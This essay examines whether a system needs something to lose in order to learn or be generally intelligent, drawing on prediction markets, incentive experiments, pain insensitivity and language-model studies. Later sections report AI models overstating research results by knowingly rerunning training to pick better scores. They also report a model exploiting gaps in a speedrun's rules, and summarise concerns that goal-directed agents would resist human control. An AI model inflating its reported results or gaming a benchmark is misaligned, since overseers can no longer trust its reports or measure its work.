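In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a certain event happens. If a contract that pays $100 when a team wins is priced at $65, the price implies a 65% chance of a win. Economists commonly believed these markets would forecast better if traders risked their own money. Emile Servan-Schreiber, who ran a play-money market called NewsFutures, recalls in Jewish World Review that he bet French wine against Californian with the economist Justin Wolfers, who thought forecasting needed real money.

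*Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared NewsFutures, a play-money exchange, with TradeSports, a real-money exchange, on 208 American football games. A market's error on each game was the probability it gave to the losing team, which averaged 0.436 with play money and 0.439 with real money. In a forecasting contest against 1,947 people, NewsFutures ranked 11th and TradeSports 12th after 14 weeks. Their prices differed by an average of 3.4 percentage points, so the markets weren't simply copying the same bookmakers.

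Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects of real money cancelled out. It probably gives people a stronger reason to look for information, but it also gives more influence to those who are rich for reasons other than predicting well, such as an inheritance. On a play-money exchange, people can get rich only by predicting well. Some NewsFutures traders had as much as 20,000 times the starting allowance, so they could move prices far more than a newcomer. Losses can therefore improve a market's forecasts even if they hurt no one and no individual trader learns anything, because a trader who is often wrong has less to bet next time.

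The play-money traders could still gain something, because the richest could bid for monthly prizes worth a few hundred dollars. Many people also follow football for fun, and money may matter more for subjects that fewer people research for pleasure. *Statistical tests of real‐money versus play‐money prediction markets* (Rosenbloom and Notz, 2006) found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate for events other than sports. Neither comparison assigned traders to a market at random, so the two kinds of market may have attracted different people.

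### A month's income for a right answer

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong. They randomly assigned students a chance to earn a bonus of either about $1.30 or about $130 for a right answer. The larger bonus was more than the typical student's monthly income.

In one problem, people had to estimate how likely a woman is to have breast cancer if her mammogram is positive. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive, as do 95 of the 990 without cancer. A woman who tests positive therefore has an 8 in 103 chance of having cancer, or about 8%, but most people give much higher answers. In a simpler problem, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5.

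Students with the larger bonus spent 39% longer on the problems, but they did much better on only one kind:

| Problem | Right with the small bonus | Change with the large bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as the bat and ball | 38% | +9.9 points |
| Mammogram-type problems stated in percentages | 11% | −2.7 points |
| Mammogram-type problems stated in whole numbers, with a diagram | 25% | +7.5 points |
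| Testing an abstract rule about cards | 19% | −4.8 points |
| Testing a rule about under-age drinking | 59% | +2.8 points |

Only the first change was statistically significant. An irrelevant random number still influenced the students' estimates when the bonus was larger. Professional economists and Harvard students had predicted much larger improvements.

These results make sense if a large stake mainly gets people to check their first answer. Someone who checks an answer of 10 shillings for the ball will find that the bat costs 110 and the two together cost 120, which is more than the total given in the problem. But someone who doesn't know how to combine the numbers in the mammogram problem can think about it for a long time without getting any closer. Across all the problems, an extra minute was associated with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of being right.

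The students could miss a bonus, but they couldn't end up worse off than before. Each also answered only two questions for the bonus, so the experiment couldn't show whether people with a lot at stake learn more over time.

### Learning from confident mistakes

Studies of memory have tested learning from mistakes more directly. *The correction of errors committed with high confidence* (Butterfield and Metcalfe, 2006) found that people easily corrected their confident errors on general-knowledge questions, as long as they were told the right answer. Psychologists call this the *hypercorrection effect*. Janet Metcalfe, a psychologist at Columbia University, gives the example in Scientific American of someone who is very confident that the capital of Canada is Toronto. After finding out that it is Ottawa, that person is very likely to remember the right answer weeks later. Most theories had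 predicted that confident errors would be hard to correct.

The effect may come from surprise and embarrassment, which make people pay attention to the correction. People in these experiments learn without losing anything material, and embarrassment hardly reduces their ability to function in any lasting way. A defender of the causal version could still count it as a small cost because it is unpleasant.

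The extra attention also helps people learn things that aren't true. In *Memory and truth*, some participants who had made an error were given another wrong answer as the correction. They too were more likely to learn the new answer if they had been confident in the old one. The average correlation between confidence and later giving the new answer was 0.40 after false corrections and 0.26 after true ones. Surprise helped people remember the feedback whether or not it was true. The benefit doesn't always last, either, as *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return* (2011) reports.

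Training a language model has a similar effect without embarrassment. Each prediction pushes up the logit of the right token in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. If the right token is "Ottawa", the push is 0.99 when the model gave it a probability of 0.01, and 0.5 when the model gave it a probability of 0.5. The loss function therefore makes a confident mistake change the model more than a hesitant one.

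In a review of research on learning from errors, Metcalfe (2017) suggests that it may be worth encouraging students to make and correct errors while little is at stake, to prepare them for high-stakes situations. This suggests that errors can be instructive without high stakes. Rewards can still help, perhaps by getting people to try. *“A” for Effort* reports that rewarding people for making an effort to remember improved their learning from errors, but only in women, and the evidence that the reward affected men and women differently was weak (p = .099).

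### Growing up without pain

Pain is perhaps the most familiar way a mistake can hurt, but people with congenital insensitivity to pain never feel it. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl who bit her fingers while teething and showed no distress. At four, she broke a bone in her foot, but because she didn't seem to be in pain, doctors mistook the redness for a skin infection and didn't take an X-ray for weeks. *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion in the non-coding region* describes a boy who was burned by hot liquid at 15 months, apparently without pain, and later injured himself, fracturing his skull several times.

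These children don't learn which movements and temperatures are harmful in the way other children do. Even the five people described in *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity to pain*, who could tell hot from cold, couldn't tell when food was hot enough to burn them. But all five had normal intellect. The British girl's cognitive development was also normal, as was the boy's comprehension at 18 months.

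One form of the condition does come with intellectual disability. *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl* explains that this form involves a gene for a receptor that responds to nerve growth factor. The mutation may therefore cause the disability by affecting the brain directly, rather than through the lack of pain.

Feeling pain therefore isn't necessary for normal human intelligence. But people with the condition still have a lot to lose, since their injuries build up and can shorten their lives, and they can still feel emotional pain. Their intelligence therefore doesn't show that a person could become intelligent with nothing to lose. Like Brand's leprosy patients, they suffer injuries without the error signal that pain would provide. A language model in training is in roughly the opposite position, because it gets plenty of error signals but its errors don't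 harm it. Other signals can also partly replace pain. The British girl stopped biting her fingers after people taught her and reasoned with her, and she gets upset when she sees blood.

### Threatening and tipping language models

Some people try to raise the stakes for a language model by threatening it or offering it money. Google co-founder Sergey Brin has said that models tend to do better when people threaten them. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested eight threats, tips and appeals on five models. One prompt offered a trillion dollars, another threatened to kick a puppy, and a third contained an email saying that the model would be shut down and replaced unless it got the question right in all 100 trials. With each prompt, every model answered each of 198 very difficult science questions and 100 engineering questions 25 times.

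The threats and tips had no reliable effect. On the science questions, only five of the 40 comparisons with an ordinary prompt showed a statistically significant difference, and the differences were small. The email made two Gemini models much worse at the engineering questions because they often responded to the email instead of answering. A prompt about paying for a mother's cancer treatment produced the largest improvement, raising one of those Gemini models' scores on the engineering questions by about 10 percentage points.

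Accuracy on individual questions rose by up to 36 points or fell by up to 35, depending on the prompt. These changes may be mostly due to chance. If a model has an even chance of getting a question right and answers it 25 times with each of two prompts, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of about 14 points. With hundreds of questions, eight prompts and five models, a few differences of 35 points are likely even if the prompts have no effect.

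The threats were false, so wrong answers had no consequences for the models. Each attempt started afresh, so the models couldn't learn from earlier answers. The experiment could therefore only show whether threats led the models to make better use of what they had already learned, and generally they didn't.

### Penalties that exist only in the prompt

Other researchers have stated a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt and let the model abstain. The earlier experiments that used such penalties in training changed the model's weights, but here the penalty is only text in the prompt.

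Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 points to 100. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but the models kept answering almost every question. Their accuracy and stated confidence also changed little as the penalty rose. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of only 51% when the penalty was 10 or more. Wang and colleagues then used its stated confidence to decide when it should abstain. This raised its average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from −0.69 to almost zero, so the model could have avoided most of its losses by acting on its own estimates.

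The reward for abstaining can matter much more than the penalty for being wrong. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5 mini that it would get 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. Whenever it abstained, they made it guess anyway to see whether it would have been wrong. It avoided 48% of its errors by abstaining. When they made the penalty 100 times as large, it avoided 47%. When they made the reward for abstaining 100 times as large, it avoided 78%, but it also withheld more right answers. With that reward, abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer only 1, so the model would have scored highest by always abstaining.

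Zong and colleagues also tested whether announced payoffs and advice about honesty made models more accurate overall, counting the guesses they had to make after abstaining. Accuracy changed only slightly. The prompts mostly affected which answers the models gave to the user.

Even when models abstain more, they may be responding to the prompt's wording rather than to the stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. Telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the confidence required to answer from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. The models still barely responded to the threshold when Moon gave them the exact probability that an answer was right and asked whether to give it, so misjudging their own chances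 can't be the whole problem.

Larger models do somewhat better. Moon notes that four leading models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at the 75% and 90% thresholds they would have scored higher by never answering.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation of why models answer when they shouldn't. The study tested ten models on unanswerable questions. The parts of a model that favour answering tend to act in its earlier layers, while the parts that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. For about 27% of the questions, the models still leaned toward answering, even though their internal states carried information about which questions were unanswerable. The study didn't vary the stakes, but it suggests that a model can fail to use such information when it has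 it.

### A betting game for language models

The best evidence that stakes help a language model learn comes from a small experiment with imaginary money. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), six models answered 100 questions in mathematics and logic. Three other models then predicted whether each answer was correct, in four rounds of 25 questions, and were told after each round which of their predictions had been right.

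In one condition, the predictors only had to say yes or no. In the other, they started with 1,000,000 "LLMCoin" and bet between 1 and 100,000 coins on each prediction. A right prediction won them as much as they had bet, and a wrong one lost it. Each predictor went through the whole task three times in each condition, for a total of nine runs and 5,400 predictions per condition. The accuracy in each round was as follows:

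| Round | Without betting | With betting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.4% | 75.3% |
| 2 | 74.7% | 79.1% |
| 3 | 80.0% | 84.4% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.2% |
| All rounds | 79.1% | 81.5% |

The overall difference isn't statistically significant (p = .089). There were thousands of predictions, but those within a run depend on one another, so the test compares nine runs with betting to nine without. Accuracy improved significantly more with betting (p = .011), rising by 12.0 points from the first round to the last, compared with 2.9 points without it.

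Accuracy improved more in the betting runs partly because they scored lower in the first round, before the predictors had received any feedback. From the second round to the fourth, accuracy rose by 8.1 points with betting and 7.6 without. Nearly all the difference in improvement therefore arose between the first two rounds, when the betting runs got better and the others got worse. If betting made the models learn faster, the difference should probably have kept growing.

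The predictors also had very little to learn, because four of the six models were right at least 90% of the time and the other two were usually wrong. A predictor that always bet on the four strong models and against the two weak ones would have been right 86% of the time without reading the questions, which is close to the betting runs' accuracy in the last round. The predictors that bet came to rate the two weak models as less likely to be right, and the whole gain came from predictions about the group of older models that included them.

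The betting and non-betting conditions differed in more than the stakes. Predictors that bet received a running balance, which summarised how well they were doing, and had to decide how sure they were of each prediction before choosing a bet. Todasco's opening instructions also addressed them as expert gamblers who hoped to earn a lot, while the other group were addressed as careful forecasters. Any of these differences could have affected accuracy. Although individual bets lost, no predictor finished a round with fewer coins than it had at the start.

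Bet size was a useful sign of confidence. Predictions with bets of up to 1,000 coins were right 74% of the time, while those with bets of 40,000 or more were right 99% of the time, though only 170 of the 5,400 bets were that large. Bet size also depended partly on the round. The predictors had enough coins for an average of at most about 6,700 per bet in the first round and nearly 29,000 in the last, so large bets were easier to make later, when the predictors were more accurate anyway. The difference between rounds can't explain the whole pattern, because even in the last round the betting runs were right only 87% of the time, well below 99%.

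A fairer experiment would add a third group that states a probability for each prediction and sees a running score, without betting coins. If that group did as well as the group that bet, the benefit would have come from thinking about confidence and getting clearer feedback. Todasco says the main result is the confidence signal, not an increase in accuracy.

Bets can also reveal mistakes without anyone placing them, because odds that guarantee a trader a profit must be inconsistent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for the probabilities of related events on the stock market. One model gave a 40% chance that a return would fall in a certain range, 38.33% for the next range, and 81.67% for either of the two. The last figure should have been 78.33%, the sum of the first two. Someone who could trade at those odds could buy a bet paying $1 on each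 range, sell a bet paying $1 on the two together, and make about 3 cents whatever happened.

### An agent that lost real money

In 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. The agent ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers, and it was told that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It lost money, partly by selling metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would stop offering discounts, but it resumed them within days.

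Although the money was Anthropic's, the losses left the agent with less to spend on stock, which reduced its ability to pursue its goal. It still didn't reliably learn from them. It could keep notes, but its weights stayed fixed, and nothing ensured that losses in one week would change what it did the next. A later version of the shop did better after Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent better tools and procedures.

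A larger loss wouldn't have fixed this, because the agent lacked a dependable way to turn any loss into a lasting change. Stakes can make people try harder and perhaps look for more information, but a developer can also get a model to do more work on a problem by letting it write out more reasoning before it answers. Surprise can draw attention to a correction, and asking for a probability can give a measure of confidence. None of these experiments shows that stakes improve learning when feedback and effort are the same. They don't rule it out either, because the students could only gain, the imaginary coins were worth nothing, and no experimenter would deliberately ruin people to test whether they learn more.

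## Whether a system with nothing to lose can be generally intelligent

If a system can correct its errors without losing anything, step 4 of the argument about costly predictions doesn't show that AI systems lack general intelligence. They may still lack it for another reason, such as a poor memory. Having something to lose could also be part of what "general intelligence" means. Researchers' accounts of general intelligence differ in what they imply about whether a system needs something to lose.

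### Four accounts of general intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They measure it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. Here π is the agent, meaning the rule by which it chooses each action from everything that has happened so far. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in the environment, which has an upper limit such as 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment with a 20-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 30-bit program.

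This account supports step 1, because nobody could train an agent in every computable environment. Legg and Hutter's earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, describes intelligence as the ability to deal with possibilities that nobody can fully anticipate. It also argues that an agent with no objective would show no sign of intelligence.

But the account doesn't support step 3. Some of the environments contain traps, where one wrong move means a low reward forever. Traps penalize the agent, but intelligent and unintelligent agents face the same ones, so traps can't be what makes an agent intelligent. And since π is a fixed rule, nothing that happens in an environment can damage it, so no agent in the formula is vulnerable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that the agent with the highest score is AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter devised.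 No computer can run AIXI exactly, and nobody can use the measure directly to test real agents.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because enough practice can produce skill at almost any single task. He instead measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills from little experience, as Bakshi (2026) explains in *What General Intelligence Requires*. If two people drive a forklift equally well, but one needed two hours of practice and the other forty, the first learned more efficiently.

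On this account, mistakes matter because they use up practice, whether or not they harm the learner. Harm could still help to explain why animals learn efficiently, since an animal that can survive eating only three poisonous mushrooms has to learn to avoid them from three at most. But a developer can also select for efficiency directly, by keeping whichever learner needs the fewest examples.

Chollet's test, ARC, consists of unfamiliar puzzles. In one version, a model has to take a series of actions, and the official set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed older actions too. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when testers kept the reasoning and condensed older material instead of removing it. The model had no more to lose in the second set-up, but it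 could build on what it had already worked out.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, compares an AI system with a well-educated adult. It uses a theory of human intelligence that psychologists developed from mental tests and gives equal weight to ten abilities, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories.

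None of the ten abilities requires having something to lose. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also excludes autonomous agency and leaves open whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it. By this definition, GPT-5 was not generally intelligent, as the argument concludes, but this was because of gaps such as its memory, not because it had nothing to lose. Developers have released several generations of models since.

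A fourth view is that an intelligent agent must have goals of its own. Sutton requires a goal, but a designer can supply it. In *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence*, Šprogar (2025) argues that a general learner can't rely only on measures of success supplied by others, because no such measure captures the variety of the real world. It needs an internal objective, such as predicting its own future inputs. His proposed test feeds a system a stream of ten-bit signals with no assigned meaning. The system predicts each signal, receives the actual one, and adjusts. It can fail at its aim, but a wrong prediction doesn't make it less able to predict the next signal.

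If "goals of its own" means goals that come from the system's need to keep itself alive, this view requires the system to have something to lose. But that is the enactive theory again, and it needs the same defence as before. Having a goal is a weaker condition. It makes loss possible, because anything that permanently hinders the goal is a loss to the agent, but it doesn't ensure that wrong predictions will hinder the goal.

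In *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026) add that an intelligent agent must monitor how well its own learning is working and change what it observes or does when things go wrong. They say that current AI systems have agency but don't meet this condition. To test a monitor of this kind, they disturbed simulated running robots that had finished training, for example by changing gravity or adding noise to their sensors. The monitor tracked how well the robots' observations and actions predicted what happened next. It detected about 89% of the disturbances, compared with 44% for a monitor based on falling rewards, and typically took less than a quarter as long.

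The comparison somewhat favors the new monitor, which combined four signals and so had more chances to raise an alarm. But each signal alone was also faster than the reward, because rewards fell only after failures accumulated, whereas predictions got worse as soon as conditions changed. This is useful evidence about step 1, because a system has to notice that a situation is unfamiliar before it can correct itself, and in this experiment it could do so before it had lost much.

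### The unharmable scholar and the two robots

A hypothetical scholar can't be harmed and doesn't eat, age or get tired, but she wants to know the truth about the past. She predicts that a buried city burned down, digs, finds no ash, and gives up her theory. Under all four accounts, she can be generally intelligent, unless goals have to come from a need to survive.

But she may still have something to lose. If she digs in the wrong place and destroys the only layer that held the evidence she needed, she will never find out what happened. She will be permanently less able to pursue her goal, so she has lost something even though she isn't injured. Caring about anything can be enough to give an agent a stake if some actions are irreversible.

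Suppose a mathematician with unlimited time guesses that a conjecture is true, spends a century trying to prove it, and then finds a counterexample. She loses nothing by being wrong, because she still has unlimited time and her mistake hasn't made any theorem harder to prove. If she is still generally intelligent, then general intelligence doesn't require costly wrong predictions.

An enactivist could reply that a being with no needs couldn't really want to know anything, so the example is impossible. We can't easily settle this just by imagining her. But suppose she was an ordinary mathematician until last night, when she became impossible to harm. This morning she continues her proof, notices an error in it, and fixes it. It would be very strange to say that she stopped being intelligent overnight. At most, then, she needed stakes to *become* intelligent. A defender of the argument could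 accept this, but step 4 is about what AI systems have to lose now, so the defender would have to rewrite the argument as a claim about how those systems developed.

The second case involves two robots that search collapsed buildings. They have the same program and behave identically, but one contains a device that destroys it if it makes a serious error. Suppose each search carries a 1% chance of such an error. Over 100 searches, the robot without the device would complete an average of 99 successfully, and the other about 63. On Legg and Hutter's account, performing well across many environments "is all that matters", so the robot with more to lose is, if anything, slightly less intelligent.

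A defender could object that a bomb is the wrong kind of stake, because it has nothing to do with how the robot works. The robot could instead depend on its own success for spare parts. But if the two robots still make the same choices and learn the same things until one of them runs out of parts, they differ in how secure they are. If dependence on spare parts made one of them learn better, they would no longer behave identically, and experiments could test whether having something to lose improves learning.

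We may have other reasons to care which robot has something to lose. People sometimes trust a ship's captain more because the captain would go down with the ship. Bakshi, a lawyer, asks what an agent needs to count as a participant in a legal order rather than an instrument within it, and being able to suffer a sanction might well be part of that. But an agent can be accountable without being especially intelligent, or the reverse.

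Intuitions about such cases are also a weak guide, because humans are the only general intelligence we know. As Bakshi points out, this makes it hard to distinguish what any general intelligence would need from what humans happen to have. All humans can be harmed by their mistakes, but that may be incidental to their intelligence, as having a liver is.

### What AI systems could do by late 2026

AI systems with no apparent stakes of their own have now solved problems that nobody had solved before. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced results from an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 major open problems and released results on 372 of them. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. For 42%, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a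 language in which a computer can check every step.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presented a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a long-standing problem about waves, and a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the claim that a basic logic problem takes exponential time to solve. Models' best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems with answers that a program can check, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

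Test scores can mislead. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. The piece also discusses a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small movements people made when it reached the right answer. But nobody can give a model such cues about an open problem, because nobody knows the answer. The proofs are therefore strong evidence that, at least in mathematics, a system can find and correct its mistakes in situations its training didn't cover without being harmed by those mistakes.

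Results in open-ended research were much worse. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a new method for training language models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips. Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and the models hadn't seen, which trains a model to teach itself from its previous mistakes.

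GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models also overstated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the better scores, although their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well.

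Other tests from 2026 found similar weaknesses. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that a benchmark based on a complex board game suggested that AI struggles to learn from experience. In November, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### How much cheap checking explains

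A computer can check a Lean proof quickly and with near certainty, and submitting an invalid proof again won't make it pass. Checking a training method is slow, and chance affects the result. If a method does nothing and its scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, so the useless method will look like an improvement.

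When results are easy to check, a developer can also discard failures. OpenAI's model produced releasable results on only about 9% of the 4,000 problems it was posed, which is still impressive because any one of those results could have been the highlight of a mathematician's year. Giving each of 4,000 research questions as much computing as Epoch gave each model would have taken 12 million hours. It is therefore a little unfair to compare the best few hundred of 4,000 attempts at mathematics with one or two attempts at inventing a training method. OpenAI's internal model may also have been stronger than the models in Epoch's test.

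Fable 5's method brought no improvement in Epoch's test, but the same model set a new record on a different task. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes this task, a speedrun in which models had to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible on a single chip. The speedrun is narrower than Epoch's task, and it also gives an agent a quick, clear measure of each attempt, which Epoch's task lacked.

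Checking can't explain everything, though. As the title of the speedrun post suggests, Fable 5 also exploited gaps in the rules, so a score that is easy to measure isn't necessarily a reliable check. Epoch found that newer models, which had probably seen the human method in training, still didn't match the method's results. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to use it and gave up after several bad experiments. Those models didn't need to discover the method, so part of the difficulty was carrying out a long project.

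More feedback doesn't always help. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a limited number of scores from a judge whose preferences they had to work out. Models generally did better with more scores, but they didn't use all the resources they had. Fable 5 was the best model when scores were scarce, but it stopped improving at the largest budget. The agents managed their budgets badly even though a limited budget is a mild form of stake, since it can run out.

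### What it would take to blame missing stakes

The overstated results are probably the best recent evidence for the view that AI systems need something to lose. The models had information showing that they were inflating their scores, but they did it anyway. A scientist who did the same could lose her reputation and her job.

But stakes can also cause overstatement. People whose jobs depend on publishing sometimes rerun an analysis until it gives the result they want. If a model lost something whenever its method failed, it would have more reason to make a failed method look successful. A stake encourages honesty only if the loss depends on the overstatement and somebody detects it.

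Suppose a researcher gains 1 point by inflating a result if nobody notices and loses 9 if somebody does. By the same arithmetic as for confidence targets, inflating the result gains points on average whenever the chance of detection is below 10%. A bigger loss can make up for a low chance of detection, but no loss will deter anyone if detection is impossible. A poisonous mushroom harms the forager who eats it even if nobody checks, but falsely claiming that a training method works has no such automatic penalty, at least until someone relies on the claim. Stakes in research therefore depend on checking and can't replace it.

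To show that missing stakes explain the poor results, an experimenter would have to change the stakes and nothing else. Epoch could give three groups of identical agents a series of unfamiliar research projects and audit every report. The first group would see its audits and lose computing time on later projects for each overstated claim. The second would see its audits but keep its computing time. The third would keep its computing time and not see its audits. If the first group did better than the second on later projects, despite having less computing time, that would be evidence that having something to lose helps. If the two did equally well and both beat the third, the information in the audits would be enough to improve the agents' work without the penalty.

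The experimenter would also need to ensure that the agents could remember the audits. An agent that starts each project with no record of the last one can't learn from either a loss or a report, which is the problem of continual learning again.

The speed of recent progress is also evidence against the idea that a lack of stakes explains most of the gap. FrontierMath scores more than doubled in nine months, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better in their test than models from a year earlier would have. Developers didn't give the models more to lose during that time. The absence of stakes might still limit how far models can go, but anyone who believes this should predict where the limit is before models reach it.

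### A predictor without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a very capable system with nothing to lose, which he and his colleagues call Scientist AI (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*). They worry that AI agents with goals will try to preserve themselves and resist human control, so their proposal is nearly the opposite of Man and Damasio's.

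*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* separates three things that people often combine. *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire and use knowledge, *affordances* are the ways a system can act on the world, and *goal-directedness* is a preference for some outcomes over others. The paper's proposed system, Scientist AI, would have a lot of intelligence, very few affordances and no goal-directedness. Its world model would produce theories of what causes what, weighted by how well they explain the evidence. Its inference machine would use all those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is correct. If two theories gave a drug a 90% and a 20% chance of working, and the evidence made the first theory three times as probable as the second, the estimate would be 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 72.5%.

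A system with nothing to lose would still have a loss in training, but Bengio and colleagues don't think that this gives it a goal. Their example is a classifier trained with the loss −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct answer. Suppose half of all mushrooms of a certain kind are poisonous. The classifier does best by giving "poisonous" a probability of 0.5, whatever anyone would like the answer to be. If the designer counts errors on poisonous mushrooms twice, the best probability rises to about 0.67. Bengio and colleagues count this lean toward one answer as a preference.

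If they are right, Scientist AI is a direct challenge to steps 2 and 3. It would have no goals that a wrong prediction could set back and no drive to keep itself running, yet it could explain unfamiliar events and report how uncertain it was. It would not be generally intelligent under the fourth account, because it has no goals. By itself, it also couldn't get a score from Legg and Hutter's formula, because it doesn't choose actions.

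But a user could easily supply the missing goal. Bengio and colleagues warn that a program could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve a goal, and then do it. The resulting agent might score very highly. Nearly all its knowledge would come from the predictor, and its goal could be a single sentence. This suggests that a system can have most of what general intelligence requires before it has a goal, let alone something to lose.

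One objection is that a system that never acts can't learn things that can be discovered only by acting, as in the apple-tasting and bandit problems. A pure predictor given only old records would be limited to what people had already tried.

Bengio and colleagues answer that predictions can be turned into experimental designs. One standard way is to choose the experiment expected to reduce uncertainty the most. Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely. In experiment A, a positive result has a 90% chance under the first theory and a 10% chance under the second. In experiment B, the chances are 60% and 50%. Experiment A would provide about 0.53 bits of information on average and experiment B about 0.007, so A is much better. The predictor only has to supply the four probabilities, because the expected information can be calculated from them with simple arithmetic.

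This is a good answer for laboratory science, where designing an experiment and running it are often separate jobs. It is weaker for skills that depend on constant feedback, such as walking on ice, because nobody can run a new experiment for every step. Somebody also has to decide which questions are worth asking, and somebody has to run the experiments and suffer when they go wrong. Scientist AI leaves the risks of exploring to people, or to other machines that they send. The 2025 paper is a research plan, so it can't show how capable such a system would be.

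### Costs borne by other people

AI systems already rely on people to absorb their losses and check their work. When Fable 5 used its computing time on a useless method, Epoch lost the money. Owen and Bye write that a human would have to check all of an AI's research carefully, which reduces the value of using it. OpenAI calls its proofs "raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. Leech and colleagues report that by 10 October, three proofs from the first release had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs, which they consider normal for work at the frontier of mathematics.

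Harm to others can prompt many of the same corrections to a system that harm to the system itself would. An autopilot loses nothing in a crash, but investigators find out what went wrong, and the manufacturer can then fix every aircraft of that type. Similarly, if a model recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, the hospital complains and the developer may change how it trains the next model. Such training can also give the model's internal states a function, as Mollo and Millière argue, although the model never suffers.

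For this to work, somebody has to notice the error, trace it to the system, and be willing and able to change the system. Each of these can fail. A user who gets a wrong date for a battle may never find out. If a million users each lose five minutes to the same mistake, the total is about 9.5 years, but no single user has much reason to report it. And a developer may earn more from a model that flatters its users than from one that corrects them. In that case, the errors harm the users, while the developer, who could fix them, has a financial reason to leave the model as it is.

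Giving a system its own stake would avoid some of these problems, because the loss would fall on the system that made the mistake. But designers would have to decide what triggers the loss, and they can get this wrong just as easily as they can choose the wrong reward. A shopping agent that loses part of its budget when it buys a faulty washing machine may learn to choose better machines, but if it loses the money when a customer complains, it may learn to discourage complaints.

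If relying on other people to find its mistakes meant that an AI system wasn't generally intelligent, most human experts wouldn't be either. Bakshi argues that even an individual's intelligence depends on institutions, incentives and knowledge that other people pass on. A mathematician relies on referees to find errors in her proofs, and a doctor relies on trials in which other people took the risks. Some independence still matters, since an AI agent that works alone for a week should be able to notice when its plan has failed.

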